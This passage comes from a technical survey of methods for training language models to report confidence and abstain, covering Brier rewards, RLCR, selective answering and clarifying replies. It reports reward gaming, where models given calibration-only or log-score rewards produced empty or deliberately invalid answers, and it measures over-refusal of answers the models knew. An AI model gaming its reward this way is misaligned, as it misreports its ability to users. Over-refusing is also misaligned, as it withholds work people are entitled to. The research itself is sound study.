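| Two stages | 42.7 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 24.2 |

The two-stage method preserved more right answers, but whether it is better depends on the penalty for errors. With a 1-point penalty, it scores 26.0 points per hundred questions for Llama, compared with 23.4 for the fixed rewards, but 2.1 for Qwen, compared with 6.8. The conditional reward encourages some of these errors. If a model is right 20% of the time, a group of eight answers has an 83% chance of including at least one right answer, and any abstention in that group would earn −1, the same as an error.

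The first stage also has to keep some reward for abstaining. When Gao and colleagues removed that reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again in the second stage, because its groups no longer contained any abstentions to reward. Che and colleagues avoid both extremes by making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. They apply the confidence threshold only after training.

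## Training a model to report its confidence

A developer can train a model to answer every question and report the probability that its answer is right, instead of training it to choose between answering and abstaining. A program then withholds the answer if that probability is below a threshold. For the bridge, the model might reply "1931, 60%". The program would release the year if the penalty for an error is 1 point (a threshold of 50%) but withhold it if the penalty is 4.5 points (82%), so the same model works with both penalties. Because the model always answers, a developer with an answer key can also count how many right answers each threshold would withhold.

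### The Brier score

The training needs a reward that is highest when the model reports its true chance of being right. Most methods use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the reported confidence c and the outcome Y, where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (c − Y)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right. The table shows the score for several possible reports.

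| Reported confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The accurate report, 0.3, has the best average. This holds for any true chance q, because the average score is:

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

Changing the model's report changes only the first term, which is zero when c equals q. A proper scoring rule is a score that is best on average when the report is accurate. The absolute difference between c and Y is not proper. In the same example, its average is 0.3 + 0.4c, which is lowest at c = 0, so it would train the model to report 0% instead of 30%.

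### Why right answers need their own reward

The second term, q(1 − q), depends on the answer the model chooses. It is largest when q is 0.5 and zero when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model trained only on the Brier score can therefore improve its score by giving a worse answer and reporting low confidence in it. If the model's probabilities for the bridge are accurate, 1931 scores 0.24 on average and 1928 scores 0.09, so the least likely year gets the best score. When q is below 0.5, even a slightly worse answer improves the score.

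In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model that got 63% of its test questions right and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to zero.

The remedy is to add a reward of w points for a right answer:

reward = w · Y + 1 − (c − Y)²

If the model reports its confidence accurately, the average reward is wq + 1 − q(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q, the probability that the answer is right, is w − 1 + 2q. The table gives the average reward for three values of the weight w.

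| Chance of being right | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

Damani and colleagues prove that a weight of 1 is enough to make the most likely answer the best choice. Che and colleagues recommend a weight above 1, because at exactly 1 the slope is zero when q is zero, so a model that is almost always wrong on a question would gain very little from its first improvements. Going from 0 to 10% right would earn it 0.01 points with a weight of 1, compared with 0.11 with a weight of 2.

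Other proper scores can fail even with a reward for right answers. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the reported confidence, so the penalty has no upper limit. If a right answer also earns 1 point, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right scores better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game with five options in which the model could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic score, the model almost always gave the invalid answer and got nothing right, while with the Brier score it got 34% right. This fault did not appear on ordinary questions, where the logarithmic version got 59.5% right and the Brier version 62.1%.

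### Why the report does not collapse

Training with an abstain action can collapse because a model that rarely answers produces almost nothing to grade. A model that always answers and reports its confidence gets a grade for every reply. If c is the reported confidence and q is the chance that the answer is correct, the average reward changes with c at a rate of 2(q − c), which is zero only when the report is accurate. If the model reports 0 for an answer with a 0.3 chance of being correct, the rate is 0.6, so training pushes the report up regardless of how many other reports are 0.

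This protection depends on grading the whole range of confidence. A developer who cares only about answers above the threshold might give every report below it the same score. Che and colleagues simulated this and found that it brings back a region where the model gets no signal, and that the learned confidence drifts to the threshold.

In the simulation where the policy with an abstain action stopped answering, the policy that reported its confidence earned 97% of the best possible score. It answered 44% of questions, and the best policy answered 47%. It also came close to the best policy when the signal was weak, although the best policy answered only 3.5% of questions in that case.

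Che and colleagues then trained the two Qwen2.5 models that had collapsed, using the same mix of hard and known questions and a weight of 2 for right answers.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 1.5B, after training (three runs) | 0.78–0.81 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 7B, after training (one run) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

Initial coverage was 0.47 on questions that the smaller model got right more than 90% of the time, so the system at first withheld about half of the answers it should have released. After training, it still withheld about a fifth, and most of those were probably over-refusals. The 7B result is much better but comes from a single run.

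A linear probe calculated these confidences from the model's hidden state after the model had read the question. The models did not state them in words. Such a probe gives one number per question, so it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The experiment is good evidence that the design avoids collapse, but it does not show that a model can learn to tell users how sure it is.

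### Training models to state their confidence

Damani and colleagues trained the model to write out its confidence, using the combined reward with a weight of 1. They called the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and finally its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation or adding a KL penalty.

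The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Each prompt had eight paragraphs. A third of the prompts contained both necessary paragraphs, a third contained one and a third contained neither, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. The table compares results on HotpotQA with averages over six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between reported confidence and accuracy, measured in ten bands of confidence.

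| Training | HotpotQA: right | AUROC | Calibration error | Other sets: right | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right answers only, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

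Rewarding only right answers left the model's stated confidence useless for deciding what to withhold. RLCR made it informative, though the model gave about one fewer right answer per hundred on HotpotQA. RLCR improved calibration more than AUROC, but AUROC matters more for abstention. A model that reported 62% for every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. With another model, OLMo-2-7B, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 but raised the AUROC only from 0.51 to 0.58.

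The calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. Answers given with 80% confidence could easily be right only 60% of the time, so the model's stated confidence still needs to be mapped to measured accuracy after this training.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidences in different answers contradicted each other. They sampled several answers to each question, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Only one year can be right for the bridge, so confidences of 0.6 for 1931, 0.3 for 1934 and 0.1 for 1928, which add up to 1, are consistent, but 0.9 for each year is not. After RLCR, the sums on HotpotQA were close to 1. On unfamiliar questions they were often above 1, though closer to it than after ordinary training. A model can thus learn to report in a single reply doubt that would otherwise show up only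 across several.

Writing out the analysis takes more computation. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's replies averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after ordinary training, though generating ten ordinary replies would take 920. Without the written analysis, it used 113 tokens, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

They also compared RLCR with training that rewarded abstention, which gave an AUROC of 0.61 on HotpotQA. But they told the abstention-trained model never to abstain and then asked for its confidence, so this is not a fair test of which design abstains better. A direct comparison would count each system's right and wrong answers at the same coverage.

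### Averaging over every threshold

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first aimed to train a model to adjust its abstentions to any threshold t given in the prompt, which they call behavioural calibration. For each training question, they drew t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an error.

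This failed when Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on mathematics problems. The model's abstentions hardly changed with the stated threshold, and it abstained too often even at t = 0, where it should have answered everything.

They then removed the threshold from the prompt and asked the model for its confidence c. A program could calculate what the model would have earned at every threshold, answering where t is at most c and abstaining where it is higher. To keep the rewards bounded, they rescaled them to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which leaves the best decision unchanged. For a right answer, the average over all thresholds is:

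∫₀ᶜ 1 dt + ∫꜀¹ (2t − 1) dt = c + (c − c²) = 2c − c²

For a wrong answer, the first part becomes −c and the total is −c². Both results equal Y − (c − Y)², the reward Damani and colleagues used. Training on the Brier score with a weight of 1 for right answers is therefore equivalent to training for every penalty at once, with all thresholds between 0 and 1 counting equally.

The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The last column counts right answers released and wrong answers withheld when the threshold is 0.5.

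| Model | Right if it answers everything | AUROC | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 34% |
| Trained on right answers only | 36.1% | 0.79 | 39% |
| Trained on the averaged reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 78% |
| GPT-5, prompted for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.71 | 72% |

The averaged reward more than doubled the share of correct decisions without reducing accuracy. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative because Wu and colleagues trained the small model on mathematics to report its confidence but only prompted GPT-5.

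They also tested the small model on SimpleQA, without any training on factual questions, and describe calibration as a skill that transfers. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. But the model got only 6% of the questions right, and its calibration error was 0.46, so it probably reported an average confidence of about 50%. At a threshold of 0.5, only 54% of its decisions to release or withhold an answer were correct, whereas withholding every answer would have been correct 94% of the time. The other 46% of its decisions either withheld right answers or released wrong ones. Since only 6% of its answers were right, it released wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions.

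The method can also train a model to report its confidence in each step of a solution. The developer has an answer key only for the final result, so the training has to combine the step confidences into one number. Multiplying them works poorly because the product can be suitably low even when no single step has low confidence. For example, ten steps at 80% give a product of 11%. Using the lowest step confidence instead forces the model to identify at least one weak step. With GPT-5 judging the steps, the AUROC rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with the product and 0.79 with the minimum.

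### Teaching the agreement rate

A developer can also fine-tune a model to state how often it would give the same answer if asked a question repeatedly. The model answers each training question ten times, and a program calculates the share of replies that give each answer. The developer then trains the model to state an answer followed by its share. After training, users need only one reply to get both the answer and the confidence estimate. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the share directly as the target confidence, so an answer that appears in six of ten replies gets a confidence of 0.6.

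*Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) maps vote shares to measured accuracy, then trains the model to report that accuracy instead of the raw vote share. With the invented results used earlier to choose a threshold, the bridge reply would become "1931, 52%" instead of "1931, 60%". The training can include wrong answers labelled with low confidence, which may teach the model to express doubt better but may also make its answers less accurate.

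*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) most directly tests how much of the information from agreement among several samples a model can convey in a single reply. It fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on agreement among ten samples.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.999 |
| Stated confidence after fine-tuning | 0.774 |
| Entropy of the token probabilities, one reply | 0.701 |
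| Stated confidence after fine-tuning on shuffled targets | 0.501 |

In the last row, the model was trained on the same answers, but with confidences from other questions. Its AUROC was no better than chance, so the gain came from the agreement rates and not from fine-tuning itself. The paper divides 0.774 by 0.999 and reports that the fine-tuned model recovered about 77.5% of the discrimination. But guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the model recovered only about 55% of the possible improvement.

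The evidence is also preliminary. The pre-registered test gave a negative result, and the positive result came from a version tried afterwards. Fine-tuning reduced the model's accuracy too. The AUROC of 0.999 for agreement is far above the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found for semantic entropy, which suggests these questions were unusually easy to separate.

Vote shares, like abstention labels based on entropy, cannot teach a model to report low confidence in errors it makes consistently. Mapping vote shares to measured accuracy lowers the target for these errors from 100% to 91% in the invented example, but every other unanimous answer gets the same target. A Brier reward penalizes high confidence in each wrong answer, so the model can learn to report lower confidence in these errors if its internal state distinguishes them from correct answers.

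*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) takes its confidence targets from a calibrated probe on the model's hidden states instead of from samples. It covers only factual questions because earlier work found that calibration did not transfer between families of tasks.

### Confidence and commitment

Training a model to report its confidence assumes that stated confidence can measure the chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) argues that in current models it mainly measures how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, without knowing that a second step would follow. In that step, each model saw its answer again and either committed to it or replaced it with "I don't know".

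Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero.

That gap alone proves little, because if a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, even if it is an honest estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removes the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can predict. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the remainder still predicted whether the model abstained, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. Token probabilities only approximate the model's evidence, and do so poorly in reasoning models, so this analysis is stronger evidence for the models that did not reason first.

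Immediately after Gemma 4 31B answered, a probe of its internal activity could predict whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but could predict whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. Changing the internal activity associated with low stated confidence made the model abstain more often.

Kumaran does not claim that stated confidence contains no information about correctness. He did not test models trained with a calibration reward, so it remains open whether training could tie the internal state more closely to correctness. Che and colleagues respond that their reward grades the report against the right answer, but they concede that they have not tested confidence stated in words. Earlier results from Damani and colleagues answer the objection better. Their training raised the AUROC of stated confidence for correctness from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA. But they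 did not measure commitment, so the gap Kumaran found could remain after such training.

Without such training, a model's stated confidence may not be the best signal for deciding when to withhold an answer. In Kumaran's tests of models that answered without reasoning, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

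## Making the decision outside the model

A model may not need to learn to abstain if a separate program can withhold its low-confidence answers. In this approach, called selective answering, the model answers every question and the program releases only the answers that score above a confidence threshold. In abstention training, the model itself learns when to withhold an answer. Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the group that developed R-Tuning) compared the two approaches and measured what causes the difference between them.

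The researchers compared the systems at matched coverage, because any system can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. For example, Qwen2.5-7B trained with TruthRL answered 72.7% of TriviaQA questions. They set the selector's threshold so that it also released 72.7% of its answers, then compared the two error rates.

### Two ways to make fewer errors

At fixed coverage, a system can reduce its errors by answering better or by withholding more wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Training corrects a net five of those answers, and the system withholds 30 answers, 25 of which were wrong before training. That leaves 40 − 5 − 25 = 10 errors among 70 answers, a risk of 14.3%.

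For any coverage c, the risk r is:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

Here r₀ is the original error rate (0.40), G_ans is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number released (5/70), and G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong (25/30). Substituting these values gives 0.571 − 0.071 − 0.357 = 0.143.

Without the five corrections, the risk would be 15/70, or 21.4%. To bring it back to 14.3% by selection alone, the system would have to withhold 30 wrong answers and no right ones.

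The formula misses some over-refusal because G_dis depends on whether the original model was wrong. If the model learns an answer during training but still abstains, the formula counts that abstention as justified.

### Where TruthRL's advantage comes from

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA). The table shows G_dis averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set, with every method matched to TruthRL's coverage. The figure for random withholding is calculated from the published results.

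| What decides which answers to withhold | Withheld questions that the original model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Chance | about 55% |
| Token probability | 59.5% |
| P(True) | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

Semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among ten sampled answers, picked out wrong answers as well as TruthRL did. A researcher who compared TruthRL only with token probability would have concluded that abstention training makes models much better at detecting their errors.

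TruthRL still had a lower average risk than semantic entropy, 26.9% compared with 31.3%, because it improved the answers, which a selector can't do. Its net corrections averaged 5.1% of the answers it released and were positive in all nine combinations. TruthRL also rewards right answers, so some improvement in accuracy is to be expected.

### Training for accuracy, then selecting

Zhang and colleagues combine a selector with a model trained to answer well, a method they call TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). They trained each model with GRPO on the same questions they used for the abstention methods, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They then fitted a probe to predict from the model's hidden state whether its answer was right.

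The table shows the average risk at each abstention method's coverage. The third column gives the results of applying semantic entropy to the original model without further training.

| Abstention method | Its risk | Original model with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
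| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a selector on the untrained model, so in these tests a developer would have gained more by not training the model and sampling ten answers instead. TruthRL was a stronger competitor, but TAPS with a probe still had a risk 1.5 points lower on average and beat it in 17 of the 27 comparisons. The results differed sharply between models. The averages below are calculated from the published risks.

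| Model | TAPS won | TruthRL won | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 0 | TAPS lower by 5.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 5 | TAPS lower by 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 5 | TruthRL lower by 0.7 |

Nearly all of the average advantage comes from Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TAPS is especially promising for reasoning models, but Qwen3-8B was the only one of the three models built to reason before answering, so this is weak evidence. Changing TruthRL's reward also barely changed its coverage, so the 27 comparisons amount to nine comparisons made three times each.

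TruthRL beat TAPS in five of the six TriviaQA comparisons on Llama and Qwen2.5, as well as four comparisons on PopQA and one on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5, TruthRL's risk was about 15% to 16%, compared with about 18% for TAPS. Overall, TAPS seems to match TruthRL on two models and beat it on the third, so it should be the baseline that a new method of abstention training has to beat.

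### Refitting the selector after training

Accuracy training improved answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every combination, but it could weaken the signals a selector depends on. On Llama, token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The probe was much less affected, probably because the researchers fitted a new one to each trained model.

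Better answers usually made up for the weaker signals. Zhang and colleagues averaged the risk over all possible coverages for 36 combinations of model, question set and signal. Accuracy training lowered that average in 28 of them.

The loss of signal also appears in other work. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that rewarding Qwen3-8B for correct mathematics raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and that its calibration became worse. The variance of its confidence also fell, from 0.006 to about 0.001.

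A selector fitted to a model can fail after the model is trained further. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) fitted several confidence estimators to a model, then applied them to the same model after reinforcement learning. One estimator's AUROC on Natural Questions fell from 0.745 to 0.491, no better than guessing. Two others, which relied less on the details of how the model reached its answer, performed as well as before or better. The parts of such a system can be replaced, but changing the model may mean refitting the selector.

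### A selector trained on graded answers

A selector can be a fine-tuned language model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, by Terven and colleagues (2026), tested this with Qwen3-14B. The model gave four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and the researchers trained an adapter on these 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was right. The adapter's only inputs are the question and the proposed answer. The baseline was P(True) from the original model. The researchers used another 500 TriviaQA questions to map both scores to measured accuracy, and tested the scores at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

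The selector raised average coverage on TriviaQA across the two thresholds from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the average error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The results for each threshold show how this happened, though one coverage figure, 41%, is calculated from the others.

| Questions and threshold | P(True): coverage | P(True): risk | Selector: coverage | Selector: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
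| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | about 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

At the lower threshold, the two systems answered almost the same share of TriviaQA questions, and the selector made about 30% fewer errors. Because coverage was nearly matched, this is the best evidence that the selector detects errors better. The extra coverage came from the higher threshold, where P(True) released only two of 2,000 answers. Applying the same 8,000 grades to the original P(True) score, as a control, brought no improvement, so the gain came from learning a new score.

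On NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, the selector was still better than P(True) on average but worse than always abstaining. At a threshold of 0.65, answering is worthwhile only if at most 35% of the released answers are wrong, and at 0.85 the limit is 15%. The selector's error rate exceeded both limits because it was too confident about questions unlike those used to calibrate it.

Strict grading may explain part of the shortfall. The researchers counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference answer exactly. One person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 marked wrong were right. With those corrections, the selector's average score on NQ-Open rose from −0.012 to −0.004, and the uncertainty range included zero. Most of the responses were not reviewed.

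Terven and colleagues also used twelve reinforcement learning runs to train the model itself to abstain. They tested larger groups of replies, training each question at several thresholds, and making the penalty depend on the threshold in the prompt. Each change helped on average, but the results varied so much between runs that none of the gains was statistically clear. The best version scored 0.009 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.042 for the selector.

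This doesn't show that reinforcement learning fails, because each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, a quarter as many as the selector. The researchers had halved the number to save time. The twelve runs still took 23.7 hours on one machine, about two hours each, while the three selector runs took 1.9 hours altogether. For a developer with a small budget, the selector was the better use of machine time.

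### What a veto can and cannot change

Average accuracy can hide the loss of right answers when a model learns to abstain. Zhang (2026) counted these losses individually in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*. Each method started from the same version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which answered multiple-choice questions about images. Some questions had no valid answer, for example because the right option was missing, and for these the model should choose "none of the above". The external check used a probe to decide when to replace the model's answer with that option.

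| Method | Correct abstentions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.6% | – | – |
| Probe, threshold set to protect right answers | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Probe, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP, trained with an added image–text signal | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

On the 5,626 answerable questions, CLIP-UP lost 62 right answers but corrected 41 wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.37 percentage points. The probe lost far fewer right answers, but only after its threshold had been chosen to limit those losses. At its default threshold, it lost more than twice as many as refusal fine-tuning did. Keeping the decision outside the model lets the developer choose how much over-refusal to accept, but does not prevent it by itself.

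The experiment covers questions that nobody could answer from the given options, so it shows little about gaps in a model's knowledge. But the last column would be zero for any veto, because a veto can remove a wrong answer but can't replace it with the right one.

### Changing the coverage later

The clearest practical argument for selective answering is that a developer can control coverage with one number, running the same model with a threshold of 0.5 for trivia and 0.9 for medicine. Zhang and colleagues measured how hard it is to control coverage with TruthRL by training five versions of Qwen2.5-7B with different rewards for abstaining. When abstaining earned −1, the same as an error, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply, although by Chow's rule that reward should make the model abstain only if its chance of being right is below 5%. Raising the reward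 further, to 0, changed coverage little.

This probably happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can remove the effect of a penalty's size. For example, in a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions, the wrong answers get an advantage of −1 and the abstentions get +1, whether abstaining earns −0.9 or 0. He, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that most groups in their training runs had only one or two distinct rewards, so the problem is common.

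He and colleagues removed the division and stated a target accuracy in each prompt. They also scaled down the rewards at high targets as training went on, so that the largest penalties would not dominate. Their model, based on Qwen3-4B, abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and about 49% at 0.9, while the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. A single trained model can therefore adjust its coverage without an external program, although earlier failures had suggested it could not.

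The model did not always reach the target accuracy, though. At the highest target, its average accuracy was nine points short, and on SimpleQA-Verified, where it could answer few of the questions correctly, it fell short by 38 points on average over all targets. With a larger model, the error rates at equal coverage were about the same as those of a model trained to report its confidence, with a threshold applied outside the model. He and colleagues' model allowed finer control, because the confidence-reporting model only gave values in steps of 0.1, so thresholds between those steps made no difference.

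An external threshold controls how many answers the system releases, but it doesn't ensure that they are worth releasing. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a threshold of 0.75 on P(True), calibrated on TriviaQA, released 29% of answers on PopQA and scored lower than always abstaining would have. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the system too cautious instead. Both results point to the same weakness as those on NQ-Open.

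A developer can also put a selector on top of a model that already abstains. Zhang and colleagues tried this with TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, and the combination was sometimes better than TAPS at low coverage. However, the selector could only reduce coverage further, because there was no answer to release where the model had abstained.

### Cost, access and portability

*Honesty over Accuracy* provides the strongest measured evidence for training the model to make the decision itself. On competition mathematics, models trained for one fixed penalty scored higher than a confidence-reporting model with an external threshold whenever errors were penalized, and the advantage was largest at high penalties. The comparison used total scores, so the advantage could reflect better answers, better decisions about when to abstain, or both. A developer who knows the penalty in advance and doesn't expect it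 to change may still do best with a model trained for it.

A developer who wants the accuracy that TAPS gets from reinforcement learning still has to do that training, and selective answering adds further work. Semantic entropy requires generating ten more answers to every question. A probe needs graded answers for fitting but then adds very little computation. P(True) requires an extra query for each answer, as well as graded answers to set its threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* measured how many graded answers were needed for one 7-billion-parameter model. With 100, the system scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. With 200 it scored higher, and using all 2,540 improved the score only slightly.

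Because a probe reads a model's hidden states, a developer without access to them can't use one, but can still use semantic entropy. A selector like the one Terven and colleagues trained could in principle also check answers from a closed model, but they tested it only on answers from the model it was built from.

The remaining argument for training is that the behaviour stays with the model when its weights are published. A company can put a selector between the model and the user in its own service, but it cannot make others who run the model do the same. This argument is plausible, but the comparisons above did not test it, and there is some evidence that trained abstention can be fragile. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to abstain according to a threshold in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 1% of questions. When the prompt also included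 a sentence asking it to reply in a few words, it answered at least 93%.

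## What to say when an answer is withheld

When a model's answers conflict too much to release one, it can say "I don't know" or reply in other ways. The table lists six possible replies to the bridge question, for which ten samples gave 1931 six times, 1934 three times and 1928 once.

| Kind of reply | Example | Samples that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival answers with weights | "Probably 1931, possibly 1934, less likely 1928." | 10, spread over three years |
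| Only what all samples agree on | "It opened between 1928 and 1934." | 10 |
| Less precise answer | "It opened in the 1930s." | 9 |
| Question back to the user | "Do you mean the road bridge or the railway bridge?" | – |
| Looking it up or asking again | "I'll check the town's records first." | – |
| Plain abstention | "I don't know when it opened." | – |

The first reply gives the user the most information. Any percentages in it should be measured accuracies, not vote shares.

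A less precise answer can pass a threshold that the exact year fails. With a penalty of 4.5 points per error, an answer needs an 82% chance of being right. If the vote shares were accurate, "1931" would fail at 60% and "in the 1930s" would pass at 90%. The developer still has to check how often broader answers are right, because all ten samples could name the wrong decade. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes earlier work by Yona and colleagues, who found that models tend to be too specific and proposed merging several sampled answers into one broader answer.

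Models rarely write such replies well without help. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) measured how well a short summary describes the spread of a model's answers. They hid one word of a new answer and had a second model predict it, once from 50 sampled answers and once from the summary. A summary scored better when the two predictions were closer. Even reasoning models struggled to describe the spread of their own answers directly, but summaries written from sampled answers were faithful.

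Spontaneous hedges are a poor guide to which answers are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, and hedging separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.56.

### Matching the reply to the cause

If the model doesn't know the answer, the first three replies still give the user what it does know, and looking it up could find the answer. A plain abstention is best when the samples have nothing useful in common. Asking the user for details won't help, because the user doesn't know the year either.

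An ambiguous question needs a different reply, because two conflicting answers can both be right. The singer on "Gimme Shelter", for example, was Merry Clayton on the record and Lisa Fischer on tour. The grading rules of *AbstentionBench* (2025) accept either a clarifying question or an answer for each reading. Under one prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), the model should ask for clarification only if it can reliably answer at least two readings and those answers differ, and it should abstain if it can't reliably answer any reading. If the town has two bridges and the model knows both dates, it should ask which bridge the user means. If it knows neither date, it should abstain, because asking would waste the user's time.

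Samples can also conflict because the question has a false premise. If a user asks when a bridge reopened after a flood that never happened, the model may give a different made-up year each time. The useful reply is "I'm not aware of any such flood." Samples can conflict because of a reasoning error too, but in that case the model may be able to solve the problem, and a second attempt could avoid the error.

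In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can choose the right kind of reply by reading their own samples. They put ten samples in a second prompt and told the model to answer if the samples agreed, ask a clarifying question if they reflected different readings of the question, and abstain if their facts conflicted. They tested six models on 1,832 Google questions, more than half of them ambiguous. Without the second prompt, the models asked for clarification or abstained on only 3% of questions.

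The models mostly abstained on questions they would have got wrong. Qwen3-14B's ordinary answers were right on 69% of the questions it then answered and on 12% of those where it abstained. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the figures were 67% and 20%, so about one in five of its abstentions was an over-refusal. After a second round of sampling, accuracy was 18.5 points higher on average with the best prompt for each model. Accuracy here excludes abstentions, so part of the gain comes from answering fewer questions.

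The models were much worse at recognizing ambiguity. Of the questions Gemini asked the user to clarify, 64% were ambiguous, compared with 54% of those it answered directly. When the prompt offered the same choices without the samples, 77% of the questions it asked the user to clarify were ambiguous. Conflicting samples seem to lead a model to invent an ambiguity that explains them. For example, models made up film adaptations to account for samples that named different actors in the same role.

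Asking a clarifying question also helps only if the model can use the reply. After a simulated user clarified the question, the semantic entropy of answers fell by 54% for Gemini but by only 2% for OLMo3-7B.

### Training a model to explain what is missing

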